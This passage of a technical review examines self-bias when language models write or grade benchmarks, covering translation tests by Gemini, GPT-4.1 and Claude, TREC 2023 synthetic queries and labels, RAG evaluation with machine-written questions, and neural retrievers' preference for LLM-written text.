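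These counts do not rule out errors in newer models' keys. Zero failures in 44 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent, and the critics would miss any mistake they all share. Authors have a reason to write harder questions as models improve, which makes a correct key more difficult to produce. If wrong labels did disappear, the *Silencer* figures for wording and topics suggest that self-bias of up to 0.045 could remain in mathematics and up to 0.014 on knowledge questions. Where the average score is 60, these amount to about 2.7 and 0.8 points.

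A later study, *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), found no clear advantage for models tested on tasks written by a model from their own family. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about 600 code-completion tasks, which nine newer models then attempted. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between the evaluated models, the task writers' families, the programming languages and the types of task, sharing a family with the task's writer had a small effect that was not statistically significant. The nine models also ranked similarly on the three sets of tasks, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 for every pair of sets.

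*DevBench* differs from *Silencer* in ways that should reduce the bias. Hidden tests run the completed code and check its behaviour, so a model cannot pass by repeating a faulty answer from the model that wrote the task unless the tests contain the same fault. Two people reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark. None of the nine evaluated models had written any of the tasks, so the experiment tested whether models related to the authoring model had an advantage, but could not detect an advantage for the authoring model itself.

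## Translation tests that rank their own author first

A sentence can have many good translations, so a translation test usually has no fixed answer key, only source texts and a way of grading the results. A model that writes such a test can gain an advantage from the texts it writes and, if it also grades the translations, from its own judgements. It cannot benefit from wrong labels, which caused most of the bias in *Silencer*.

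Xu and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, measured these effects in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, first released in September 2025 as *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-generated Translation Benchmarks*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote a set of source texts. All three models translated every set, and the model that wrote a set graded all the translations of it. On average, each model ranked first on its own test.

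### How the models made their tests

The study reused a method that Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Zero-shot Benchmarking*. One prompt asks a model to write test items, and a second asks a model to grade the answers. A 500-item English chat benchmark made this way cost about $5.

Each request for a source text combined a topic, a subtopic, one of 18 styles and a length, all chosen at random to keep the texts varied. For example, a model might have to write a short humorous text about quantum computing in Bemba, a language of Zambia. The other source languages in the main results were Aymara (spoken in the Andes), Luo (East Africa) and Kurdish. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, along with an English reference translation of each. The grader received only the source text and a translation, not the reference, and marked the translation from 1 to 6 for qualities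 such as accuracy, grammar and completeness.

Xu and colleagues chose languages with little training text because frontier models translate the major languages almost perfectly, which leaves no differences to measure. This choice also limited the study to three models as authors, because Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3, whose weights anyone can download, could not write good enough texts in these languages.

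Pombal and colleagues had already checked the method against human rankings. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and graded the test, the test put two translation systems in the same order as professional evaluators did in 79 percent of 143 comparisons. The best automatic metrics, which used professionally written texts, reached 83 percent. But such a check can easily miss source-model bias. The English chat benchmark ranked 22 models, or 231 pairs. If it had wrongly moved one model up five places, only five pairs would have changed order, and agreement with the human ranking would have fallen by about two percentage points at most.

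### Bias measured in places

For each text, the grades give the three translations a rank, with 1 the best and 3 the worst. Write *θ*(A, B) for model A's average rank on B's test. Then

bias of A = *θ*(A, A) − average of *θ*(A, B) over the other models B

A negative bias means a model ranks higher on its own test than on the others. With three models, the bias can range from −2 to +2. A bias of −0.5 means the model gains half a place on average, for example by moving up one place on half of the texts.

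The formula adapts the statistical definition of bias, which is the gap between an estimate and the true value. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applied that definition to models' judgements of their own output. The formula here uses the other models' rankings in place of the true value. Ranks also make it possible to compare graders that use different scales.

These are the average ranks over the four languages:

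| Evaluated model | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Gemini's bias is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261. The same calculation for each language gives:

| Source language | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | −0.591 | −0.202 | −0.617 |
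| Aymara | −0.157 | −0.315 | −0.617 |
| Luo | −0.300 | −0.508 | −0.540 |
| Kurdish | +0.005 | −0.150 | −0.425 |
| Average | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All twelve values except Gemini's on Kurdish are negative and statistically significant. Xu and colleagues suggest that models have seen more Kurdish than Bemba, Aymara or Luo, and so their Kurdish is more varied and less recognisable. The other two models' results fit this explanation, since both had their smallest bias on Kurdish.

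Ties distort the individual figures. If every text had a clear first, second and third, the ranks in each column of the first table would add up to 6. They add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so ties must be common, and tied models evidently share the better rank. A test with many ties therefore improves every model's rank. Claude's test has the lowest total, so some of Claude's −0.550 comes from ties rather than authorship.

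The bias factor from the previous section corrects for this by subtracting each test's average first. It gives −0.265 for Gemini, −0.398 for GPT-4.1 and −0.441 for Claude. All three models still favour themselves, and the average remains −0.368, but most of the difference between Claude and GPT-4.1 disappears.

### What two peers can establish

Each model's bias depends on only two other tests, so a single unusual test can produce much of the bias. On Bemba, GPT-4.1's average rank was 1.18 on its own test, 1.21 on Gemini's and 1.54 on Claude's. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so nearly all of GPT-4.1's bias of −0.202 comes from the comparison with Claude's test.

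The formula also assumes that the other two models judge fairly. Claude came third on both of their tests and first on its own. Claude may overrate itself, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 may also share a bias against its style. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative preference, not distance from the truth. Professional evaluators ranked all three models at WMT25, the 2025 edition of an annual translation competition, but the bias formula does not use those rankings.

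With only three models, the formula also overstates how far a model moves up on its own test. Suppose authorship lifts each model by 0.2 places on its own test, and the other two each drop 0.1 places as a result. The formula then subtracts +0.1 from −0.2 and gives −0.3, which is 50 percent larger than the actual gain. With ten models, it would overstate the gain by only 11 percent.

### Writing the test and grading the answers

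To separate source-model bias from judge self-preference, Xu and colleagues also tested the models as writers and as judges separately. In one test, the models wrote the source texts and an automatic metric, MetricX, graded the translations. In the other, the models graded translations of 200 texts per language from FLORES-200, a human-made translation dataset.

| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude | Average |
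|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the test | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 | −0.152 |
| Grades the answers | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 | −0.349 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 | −0.368 |

Both writing and grading the tests produced significantly more bias than writing alone for all three models. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The grading figures make that less certain, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they graded human-written texts than when they graded their own tests. Only Claude showed more bias in both roles together than in either one alone. The texts differ between these two setups, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they are no evidence that the effects simply add up.

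For all three models, grading had a larger effect on bias than writing the texts. Replacing the grader would therefore probably reduce a translation benchmark's bias more than replacing the model that wrote its texts. Most of GPT-4.1's combined bias would remain, though, since its bias was still −0.239 with an independent metric.

Some of the grading effect may come from poor judgement rather than favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues traced most apparent self-preference to questions the judge could not answer, and translation from Bemba is hard for all three models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. That explanation works less well here, because a model with better translations should also rank higher on the other models' tests.

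The writing figures depend on the quality of MetricX, which Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues trained at Google on human ratings of earlier translations (*MetricX-24*, 2024). Two of them also worked on the bias study. This need not favour Gemini, because a constant preference for its translations would raise its rank on all three tests and cancel out when the tests are compared.

A bigger concern is whether the metric works well on the source languages. *SSA-COMET* (2025) notes that neural metrics, which are trained language models, do poorly on under-represented African languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that such metrics gave different sentences in those two West African languages nearly the same internal representation, which makes good and bad translations hard to tell apart. The *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated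 Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) list robustness across languages as a major challenge.

Random errors in the metric would shrink the measured bias, so the true effect of writing the test could be larger than the bias in the table. Google's newer metric, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), might reduce those errors. It replaces the older base model with Gemma 3, and its developers expect it to handle more languages well. But Gemma comes from the same research as Gemini, so the new metric would be a less independent grader in this experiment.

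### Avoiding sentences that are hard to translate

Xu and colleagues propose two reasons why writing the test helps a model. The first is that a model asked for a text and its translation together may avoid sentences it cannot translate well. To test this, they had the models write source texts without references. MetricX gives lower scores to better translations, and its scores were lower for the texts that came with references:

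| Source language | What the model wrote | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | Source only | 8.49 | 5.33 | 4.07 |
| Bemba | Source and reference | 2.73 | 4.76 | 3.89 |
| Aymara | Source only | 12.9 | 10.4 | 8.29 |
| Aymara | Source and reference | 7.54 | 9.60 | 8.13 |

When a model wrote the reference translation as well as the source text, its texts became easier to translate, especially Gemini's. An easier test is not necessarily biased, and Gemini's large improvement may have another cause. Many of the source texts it wrote without references were highly repetitive, as described below, and repetitive text is hard to translate well.

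The bias figures are better evidence of whether avoiding hard sentences is the main cause. If it were, the bias should have shrunk once the models no longer wrote references. On Bemba, with each model still grading its own test, Gemini's bias shrank from −0.591 to −0.515, but GPT-4.1's grew from −0.202 to −0.253 and Claude's from −0.617 to −0.763. Avoidance may add to the bias, but most of it must have other causes.

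### Repetitive writing in languages a model knows poorly

The second proposed cause is that a model's own typical phrasing helps it both translate a text and grade the result. In a language it handles poorly, a model reuses a small set of phrases, which makes its texts more distinctive.

To measure the habits, Xu and colleagues used chrF, a score for how many short character sequences two texts share. Let *P* be the share of the first text's sequences that also occur in the second, and *R* the share of the second text's sequences that occur in the first. In its usual form, chrF counts sequences of up to six characters and combines the shares as

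chrF = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

For example, "water" contains the two-character sequences wa, at, te and er, and "later" contains la, at, te and er. Three of the four match, so *P* and *R* are both 0.75, and the score for two-character sequences is 75.

For each text, the researchers found the five most similar texts in a given model's set and averaged the scores. They then averaged over all the texts. For Bemba, the results were:

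| Texts by | Compared with Gemini's texts | With GPT-4.1's | With Claude's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 35.8 | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.3 | 37.8 | 31.6 |
| Claude | 36.4 | 36.0 | 38.6 |

Each model's texts were most similar to its own other texts, despite covering different topics. Texts by other models could share a topic, which should have raised their similarity, so the comparison if anything understates the effect. Still, the sets overlap a good deal. Claude's texts resembled Gemini's (36.4) slightly more than Gemini's resembled one another (35.8).

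A second measure, the type-token ratio, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. The texts from all three models had lower ratios than the FLORES texts in the same languages. Part of that difference probably comes from length, because longer texts repeat more words and FLORES consists of single sentences.

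Xu and colleagues also measured the differences between the models using Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values. A *d* of 0.5 is a medium difference and 0.8 is a large one. The *d* was 0.66 between Claude and GPT-4.1, 0.78 between Gemini and GPT-4.1, and 1.49 between Gemini and Claude.

Gemini's low variety came partly from degeneration, in which a model gets stuck repeating the same words. Xu and colleagues counted a text as degenerate if it contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. They found that 22.3 percent of Gemini's texts were degenerate, compared with 5.8 percent of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats *lurawinak*, "activities", more than fifty times. All the models ran at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token every time. This tends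 to encourage such loops, so a higher temperature might have produced fewer.

When Gemini translated the phone text, it left out the repetition and wrote only "various other activities". Xu and colleagues argue that a model repairs its own degenerate texts better than other models do, and that this raises its score. But the difference was small. Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of the 89 degenerate texts it had written, while GPT-4.1 removed it from 8 of them and Claude from 5. GPT-4.1 had no advantage on its own 23 degenerate texts. It and Gemini each repaired 4, and Claude repaired 5.

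Degeneration cannot be the main cause, because Claude produced no degenerate texts and had the largest average bias. If repetitive writing explains the bias, it must do so mostly through subtler habits.

### Keeping the most varied texts

If similar texts cause the bias, removing them should reduce it. Xu and colleagues selected three sets from each model's 200 texts, made up of the 50 most similar to the model's other texts, the 50 least similar, and 50 chosen at random. They recalculated the bias for each set, averaged over Aymara and Bemba, with each model grading its own test.

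| Texts kept | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

The most varied texts produced significantly less bias than the most similar ones for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT-4.1. The practical benefit is the reduction in bias compared with random texts, which was about a quarter for Gemini, 3 percent for Claude and zero for GPT-4.1. Keeping only the most varied texts also discards three quarters of the test.

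The experiment gives only partial evidence that low variety causes the bias, because the three subsets may also differ in length, difficulty and topic. For Gemini, choosing varied texts probably removes many degenerate ones, which may explain the improvement. A stronger test would rewrite the same content in more and less varied language and compare the bias. The rewording step in *Silencer* comes closer to this, but it changes both which model words the text and how varied the wording is.

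Benchmark designers can also aim for variety when the model writes the texts. In *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), whose team overlaps with the bias study's, compared several ways of writing English source texts. They scored variety with chrF, with higher values meaning less similar texts. A hundred texts from a human-made test scored 0.76. Asking a model for difficult texts with no list of topics gave only 0.24, but showing it the texts it had already written raised this to 0.73. Having the model revise human texts gave 0.77. Zouhar and colleagues did not test whether the extra variety reduced self-bias.

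Pombal and colleagues also found that varying more attributes in the writing prompt improved a benchmark's agreement with human rankings by more than six percentage points, while increasing its size from 100 to 500 items improved it by only 2.5 points.

### Why the bias nearly vanishes with English texts

Xu and colleagues also reversed the direction, so that the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara.

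| Direction | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba to English | −0.591 | −0.202 | −0.617 |
| English to Bemba | −0.145 | +0.103 | +0.138 |
| Aymara to English | −0.157 | −0.315 | −0.617 |
| English to Aymara | +0.016 | −0.092 | +0.069 |

The average bias was −0.42 into English and +0.01 out of it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to proficiency, because all three models write English well, with similar and more human-like variety, which makes their texts harder to tell apart. The type-token ratios support this explanation. The difference between Gemini and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.78 to 0.19, and the difference between Claude and GPT-4.1 fell from 0.66 to 0.11. In the English texts for the Bemba test, Claude's writing was only 0.4 points more similar to its own than to GPT-4.1's, compared with 2.7 points when it wrote in Bemba.

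However, reversing the direction changes the language of the answers as well as the language of the test. When the models graded translations of human-written texts, their average bias was −0.349 into English and +0.013 out of English. The models wrote none of those source texts, so their writing habits cannot explain the difference. Perhaps a model recognises its own style in an English translation but not in a Bemba one. The reversal supports the idea that language proficiency matters, but part of the effect probably comes from grading.

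The effect of writing the test changed too. With MetricX as the grader, the bias for tests in English was close to zero for all three models: +0.024 for Gemini, +0.054 for GPT-4.1 and −0.076 for Claude. However, MetricX may also be worse at judging translations into Bemba and Aymara, which would hide some of the bias.

A cleaner comparison would keep English as the target and change only the source language. Xu and colleagues tried this with Chinese, but the scores were too close to the maximum of 6 to be useful. Each model still gave its own translations the highest average grade. Gemini gave itself 6.000 and the other two 5.998. Claude gave itself 5.633, compared with 5.584 for Gemini and 5.542 for GPT-4.1.

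Zouhar and colleagues found no discernible bias in a related experiment with English source texts. A model repeatedly revised a text to make it harder to translate, seeing a translation system's latest attempt before each revision. The researchers used several models as the writer, including some that also served as the translation system, to see whether a model had trouble writing texts that were difficult for itself. All the writers were Google models, which may share many tendencies, so the result is weak evidence about models from different developers.

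### Open-ended questions

Xu and colleagues also found self-bias outside translation. They had the models write questions in the style of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers to a question. The models wrote in English, Korean, Bemba and Aymara, then answered the questions and graded the answers from 1 to 6.

Good command of the language did not remove the bias completely, as GPT-4.1 still had a bias of −0.205 in English. One possible reason is that GPT-4.1's English is more distinctive than Gemini's or Claude's. In the translation experiment, its English texts were about 2 points more similar to one another than to any other model's, compared with 0.3 points or less for Gemini and Claude. But GPT-4.1 showed no consistent bias when it wrote English texts for translation, so distinctiveness can only be part of the reason.

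Grading may matter more for open-ended questions. One English example asks, in verse, "what unseen current shapes the City's final line?" This has many possible answers, and a grader may prefer the one that fits its own interpretation. Each model graded the answers to its own questions, so the −0.205 combines any bias from the questions with any bias from the grading.

### Ranking weaker models

The three frontier models' tests gave much more similar rankings for models that had not written any of the tests. Xu and colleagues had Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3 translate the Bemba tests, then calculated each model's average rank.

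| Evaluated model | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.125 | 1.110 | 1.160 |
| Mistral Large | 1.675 | 1.623 | 1.630 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.335 | 2.558 | 2.285 |

All three tests ranked the models in the same order. The largest difference was for Qwen3, which ranked about a quarter of a place lower on GPT-4.1's test than on the other two. Gemini's test did not noticeably favour Gemma, although both models come from Google.

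These models are easier to rank because none of them wrote a test and they differ more in quality. Neighbouring models in the table are about 0.5 to 0.9 places apart. On tests written by their rivals, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude had average ranks of 1.48, 1.52 and 1.67 across the four languages, and the largest gap between neighbours was 0.16 places. The smallest average self-bias was 0.26, which is enough to put any of the three first on its own test.

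## Search and document question-answering tests with machine-written questions

In the translation tests, each evaluated system was a single model. A search system may combine several models, such as one that finds documents and another that reorders them, so some of the evaluated systems may include the model that wrote the test's queries.

A retrieval test collection has queries, a fixed set of documents, and relevance labels that record how well a document answers a query. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for every query. NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) adds up the relevance of the listed documents, giving less weight to those further down, and divides by the total for the best possible order. MAP (mean average precision) calculates, at each relevant document in the list, the share of documents up to and including that one that are relevant, then averages these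 shares within each query and across queries. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

### Machine-written queries at TREC 2023

Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied a collection in which both the queries and the labels include human and machine versions. It comes from the 2023 Deep Learning Track of TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards agency NIST. According to Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2023 Deep Learning Track*, five groups submitted 35 runs, where a run is one system's ranked lists for all the queries. The runs ranked short passages from a set of 138 million. NIST assessors labelled passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

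Of the 82 queries, 51 came from users of the Bing search engine, 18 from GPT-4 and 13 from T5, a much smaller language model trained to write search queries. *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same data, describes how the two models wrote their queries. The team drew 1,000 random passages and had GPT-4 screen out the poor ones. Each model then wrote queries that the remaining passages would answer. Assessors kept 18 of 49 queries from GPT-4 and 13 of 48 from T5, dropping those that made little sense or had too few or too many relevant passages. The results therefore apply only to the machine-written queries that people judged usable, about a third of the total.

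Real queries averaged 5.8 words and T5's averaged 5.7, while GPT-4's averaged 10.7. "What" made up 7.1 percent of the words in real queries and 3.7 percent in machine-written ones, but much of that difference comes from GPT-4's longer queries. "What" appeared 0.41 times per real query and 0.32 times per machine-written query. The gap was larger for "how", which appeared 0.25 times per real query and 0.10 times per machine-written query.

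GPT-4 also labelled the 22,327 pairs of queries and passages that people had labelled. Its labels were 0.28 higher on average. It found at least some relevance in 42 percent of the passages that people had called irrelevant, but gave the top label to only 42 percent of those that people had rated perfect.

### What the regression tested

The 2025 study sorted the runs by whether they used a GPT model (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4), a T5 model, both, or neither. The runs dated from 2023, when Craswell and colleagues found that runs that prompted a large language model had just overtaken runs built on smaller fine-tuned models. Nearly every kind of system scored higher on the machine-written queries than on the real ones.

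The track overview and the 2024 study found no clear sign that GPT-4's queries favoured GPT systems or that T5's queries favoured T5 systems. However, the 2025 study, which shares several authors with them, concluded from similar plots of the same runs that GPT-4's queries and labels consistently favoured GPT systems.

Rahmani and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects regression to 5,740 scores, one for each combination of 35 runs, 82 queries and two sources of labels. In simplified form,

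score = baseline + label source + system type + query author + (label source × system type) + (label source × query author) + other terms + run effect + error

The run effect accounts for some runs being better overall. Each product, or interaction, measures whether GPT-4's labels change scores more for one group than for another. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this large if there were no real effect.

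| Term | MAP | *p* | NDCG | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels | +0.069 | <0.001 | +0.207 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4 query | +0.030 | 0.002 | +0.059 | <0.001 |
| GPT-4 labels × GPT system | +0.032 | 0.006 | +0.018 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4 labels × T5 system | −0.001 | 0.927 | +0.008 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4 labels × system with both | −0.027 | 0.014 | +0.003 | 0.827 |
| GPT-4 labels × GPT-4 query | +0.026 | 0.049 | −0.040 | 0.030 |

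GPT-4's labels raise scores on both measures. The regression also lets the effect vary with query length and other features, so the figures of 0.069 and 0.207 apply to a traditional system when those features equal zero and are not simple averages. The MAP effect falls by 0.011 for each extra word in the query. If the study entered length as a plain word count, a six-word query would reduce the effect from 0.069 to 0.003. The average rise in MAP could therefore be much smaller than the 0.069 in the table.

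The evidence that GPT-4's labels favour GPT systems is weak. GPT systems gained an extra 0.032 on MAP, but the difference on NDCG was too small to distinguish from zero. Systems that combined GPT with T5 lost 0.027 on MAP, although a preference for GPT's choices should have helped them too. The *p*-values may also be too low, because the 35 runs came from only five groups, and runs from one group often share components.

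The regression can't show whether GPT-written queries favour GPT systems, because it has no interaction between system type and query author. The "GPT-4 query" term shows only that GPT-4's queries were easier for systems in general, and the last row shows how GPT-4's labels affected scores on its own queries, again for all systems together. The regression is therefore evidence about GPT-4 as a judge. The study's only evidence about GPT-4 as a source model is the plots, and with 18 queries, a small advantage could easily not show up in them.

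### Absolute scores and rankings

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that synthetic data distort absolute scores more than comparisons between systems. This is partly a matter of arithmetic, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. To measure how well two rankings agree, the TREC studies use Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

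Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Craswell and colleagues report a τ of 0.8487 between the rankings from human and machine queries, both with human labels. The 35 runs form 595 pairs, so about 45 pairs changed order. When GPT-4 supplied the labels for the machine queries as well, τ against the fully human test was 0.8568 in the 2024 study.

When the 2024 study counted only the passage used to generate each machine-written query as relevant, τ fell much further, to 0.157. Many other passages also answered these queries, and a system that found them got no credit.

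A large gain for one system would reverse only a few pairs, so τ can stay high despite it. A ranking can also stay the same while the gaps between systems shrink. In the regression, among systems using the same number of models, those with both GPT and T5 led GPT-only systems on MAP by 0.143 under human labels and by 0.084, about two fifths less, under GPT-4's labels. Two sets of a few dozen human queries would also disagree somewhat, so it is unclear how much of the reordering comes from machine authorship.

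A much larger test also found a large difference in scores but similar rankings. For *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) had 25 models write 62,899 documents on subjects from the Library of Congress catalogue. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on some of these documents scored 0.88 out of 1 at identifying the subjects of the others, but 0.32 on passages from human-written books. Yet 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, ranked similarly on SHELF and on human-made sets. Their SHELF ranking had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking on the book passages and 0.77 with their ranking on library records. The rankings on the two human-made sets were closer to each other, with a correlation of 0.96.

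Scores were higher partly because the machine-written documents often contained words from their own subject labels. Removing those words lowered the embedding models' scores by 3.4 points on SHELF and 1.2 points on the books, but hardly changed the models' ranking. Bommarito also had four language models sort the documents by subject and found no consistent advantage on documents written by models from their own families. The differences in accuracy ranged from −5.3 to +2.7 points.

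### Questions for systems that search and then answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems search a document collection for passages related to a question and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, asked whether machine-written questions could help a company choose the settings for such a system.

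The study used four datasets. SQuAD and ASQA are public sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. SQuAD has short answers, while ASQA has long answers to ambiguous questions. Launchpad and Sales contain real questions to internal chatbots at the software company Pega. Each dataset supplied between 94 and 100 human questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 more for each, along with reference answers, from documents in the same collections.

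In the first experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote all the answers while the search settings varied. The system retrieved up to one, five or ten passages, or exactly ten regardless of how well they matched. The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared answers written by GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

The human and machine questions gave similar rankings of the search settings on most measures. The average τ over the four datasets was 0.84 for BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with the reference answer. It was 0.67 for ROUGE, a related measure, and also 0.67 for similarity of meaning. The rankings of the answer-writing models did not agree dependably on any dataset or measure, and several τ values were close to zero or negative.

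These figures rest on very few systems. Four settings form only six pairs, so a single swapped pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67, and a random order would reach at least 0.67 one time in six. The settings were also easy to tell apart, because retrieving more passages usually improved the answers. Almost any reasonable test might rank retrieving one passage below retrieving ten, while five language models with similar scores are harder to separate with 100 questions. This difference in difficulty could explain part of the contrast between the experiments.

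The search results also had an exception in context precision, which measures whether useful passages come first and had an average τ of only 0.08. GPT-4o wrote each question from one document, and the top search result was usually enough to answer it. People's questions often needed more than one passage, so the machine-written questions made searching look easier than it was.

van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations for the unreliable model rankings. One is task mismatch. In three of the datasets, people's questions were often vague, while GPT-4o's were more specific and technical. SQuAD differed in another way, with human answers averaging four words where GPT-4o wrote full sentences. A mismatch could also affect models unequally through refusals, which scored zero on the other measures. A cautious model that declines vague questions would lose points on the human test but few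 on GPT-4o's clearer one.

The other explanation is that answers in GPT-4o's style may have scored higher, because GPT-4o wrote the questions and reference answers and was also one of the models being ranked. Similarity to the reference answers cannot be the whole cause, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that did not use those answers. Familiar wording in the questions could still have helped GPT-4o.

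Task mismatch has better support than the style explanation, because the differences between the questions are visible, while the study never tested the effect of style. Having Claude write the questions by the same method would test it. If GPT-4o's score then fell relative to Claude's, authorship would be the likelier cause.

The human tests also depend partly on language models, because an expert made the Launchpad and Sales reference answers by editing the chatbots' output. Those answers may still favour models that write like the chatbots, so when a machine-written test disagrees with the human ranking, the machine-written test is not always wrong.

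### Search systems that prefer machine-written documents

Machine-written documents can also affect a search test. A neural retriever turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that these retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning, which they called source bias. It differs from source-model bias in that the retriever did not write the text it ranks higher.

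Dai and colleagues took scientific abstracts from a dataset called SciFact and Wikipedia passages from another called NQ320K, and asked Llama 2 to rewrite each one. They put both versions in one collection and gave them the same relevance labels. In a check of 50 pairs from each dataset, people found the two versions equally relevant in at least 98 percent of cases. The team then calculated NDCG twice from each ranked list, once counting only the human versions as relevant (*H*) and once counting only the rewritten ones (*L*):

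relative difference = 100 × (*H* − *L*) / (½ × (*H* + *L*))

The retriever ANCE scored *H* = 15.3 and *L* = 24.7 on SciFact when only the first search result was counted, a relative difference of −47. A negative value means that the retriever tends to rank the machine version higher.

| Retriever | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (matches words) | +25.6 | +70.5 |
| BM25 (matches words) | +23.9 | +16.5 |
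| ANCE (neural) | −47.0 | −26.9 |
| BERM (neural) | −37.0 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B (neural) | −45.3 | −7.1 |
| Contriever (neural) | −25.5 | −22.6 |

All four neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten text higher, while the two word-matching retrievers tended to rank the original higher. Dai and colleagues suggest that the word-matching retrievers did so because people's queries share more wording with human documents. This bias towards human text was less stable, and when ChatGPT did the rewriting, BM25 showed no bias in its first result, while the neural retrievers still ranked the machine text higher. The differences were also smaller over the first five results (−14 for ANCE on SciFact) because both versions often appeared among them.

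### Whether perplexity explains the preference

The rewritten texts had lower perplexity, and Dai and colleagues proposed that this made them easier for neural retrievers to match. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by having Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures produced less random text with lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave it higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets.

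They then estimated the causal effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. Ten of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, and all ten were negative, as the theory predicts. But only one of the six estimates on SCIDOCS, a set of scientific papers, was significant.

The method assumes that machine authorship affects a document's score only by changing its perplexity. With two kinds of author, the estimate is the difference in average score between machine and human text, divided by the difference in average perplexity. If rewriting also removes digressions or makes the wording more specific, the estimate includes the effects of those changes too. The temperature experiment is better evidence because it compares machine texts with one another, although temperature may also change other properties of the text besides perplexity.

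Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested perplexity more directly. For each query, they checked whether the retriever gave a higher relevance score to the version of the document with lower perplexity, as measured with the retriever's own internal network. If perplexity drove the preference, this should have happened well over half the time, but the rates were near or below 50 percent, including 42.2 percent for Contriever on SciFact.

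### Learning the preference from training data

Xion and Nejdl traced the bias to training instead. The four neural retrievers in the original study were trained on MS MARCO, a large set of Bing queries with passages that people had marked as relevant. Before this training, Contriever ranked human-written text higher, with relative differences of +19.9 on SciFact and +17.7 on NQ320K. After it, Contriever ranked machine-written text higher, with differences of −25.5 and −22.6.

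Results for the other four retrievers were less consistent. After training on MS MARCO, they preferred machine text in seven of eight comparisons and human text in the eighth, but in two of the seven their preference for machine text had been even stronger before training. Three of the four also became much worse at finding relevant documents, which makes their preferences harder to interpret. Training on human-written NQ320K passages instead made all four prefer human text on that dataset, so training on relevance labels does not always create the bias.

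Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, which tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, though not always significantly. Retrievers without such training gave mixed results. After the team trained three of these on MS MARCO, they favoured machine text in 38 of 42 combinations. The preference remained when the team lengthened the machine passages, which had often been shorter than the human ones.

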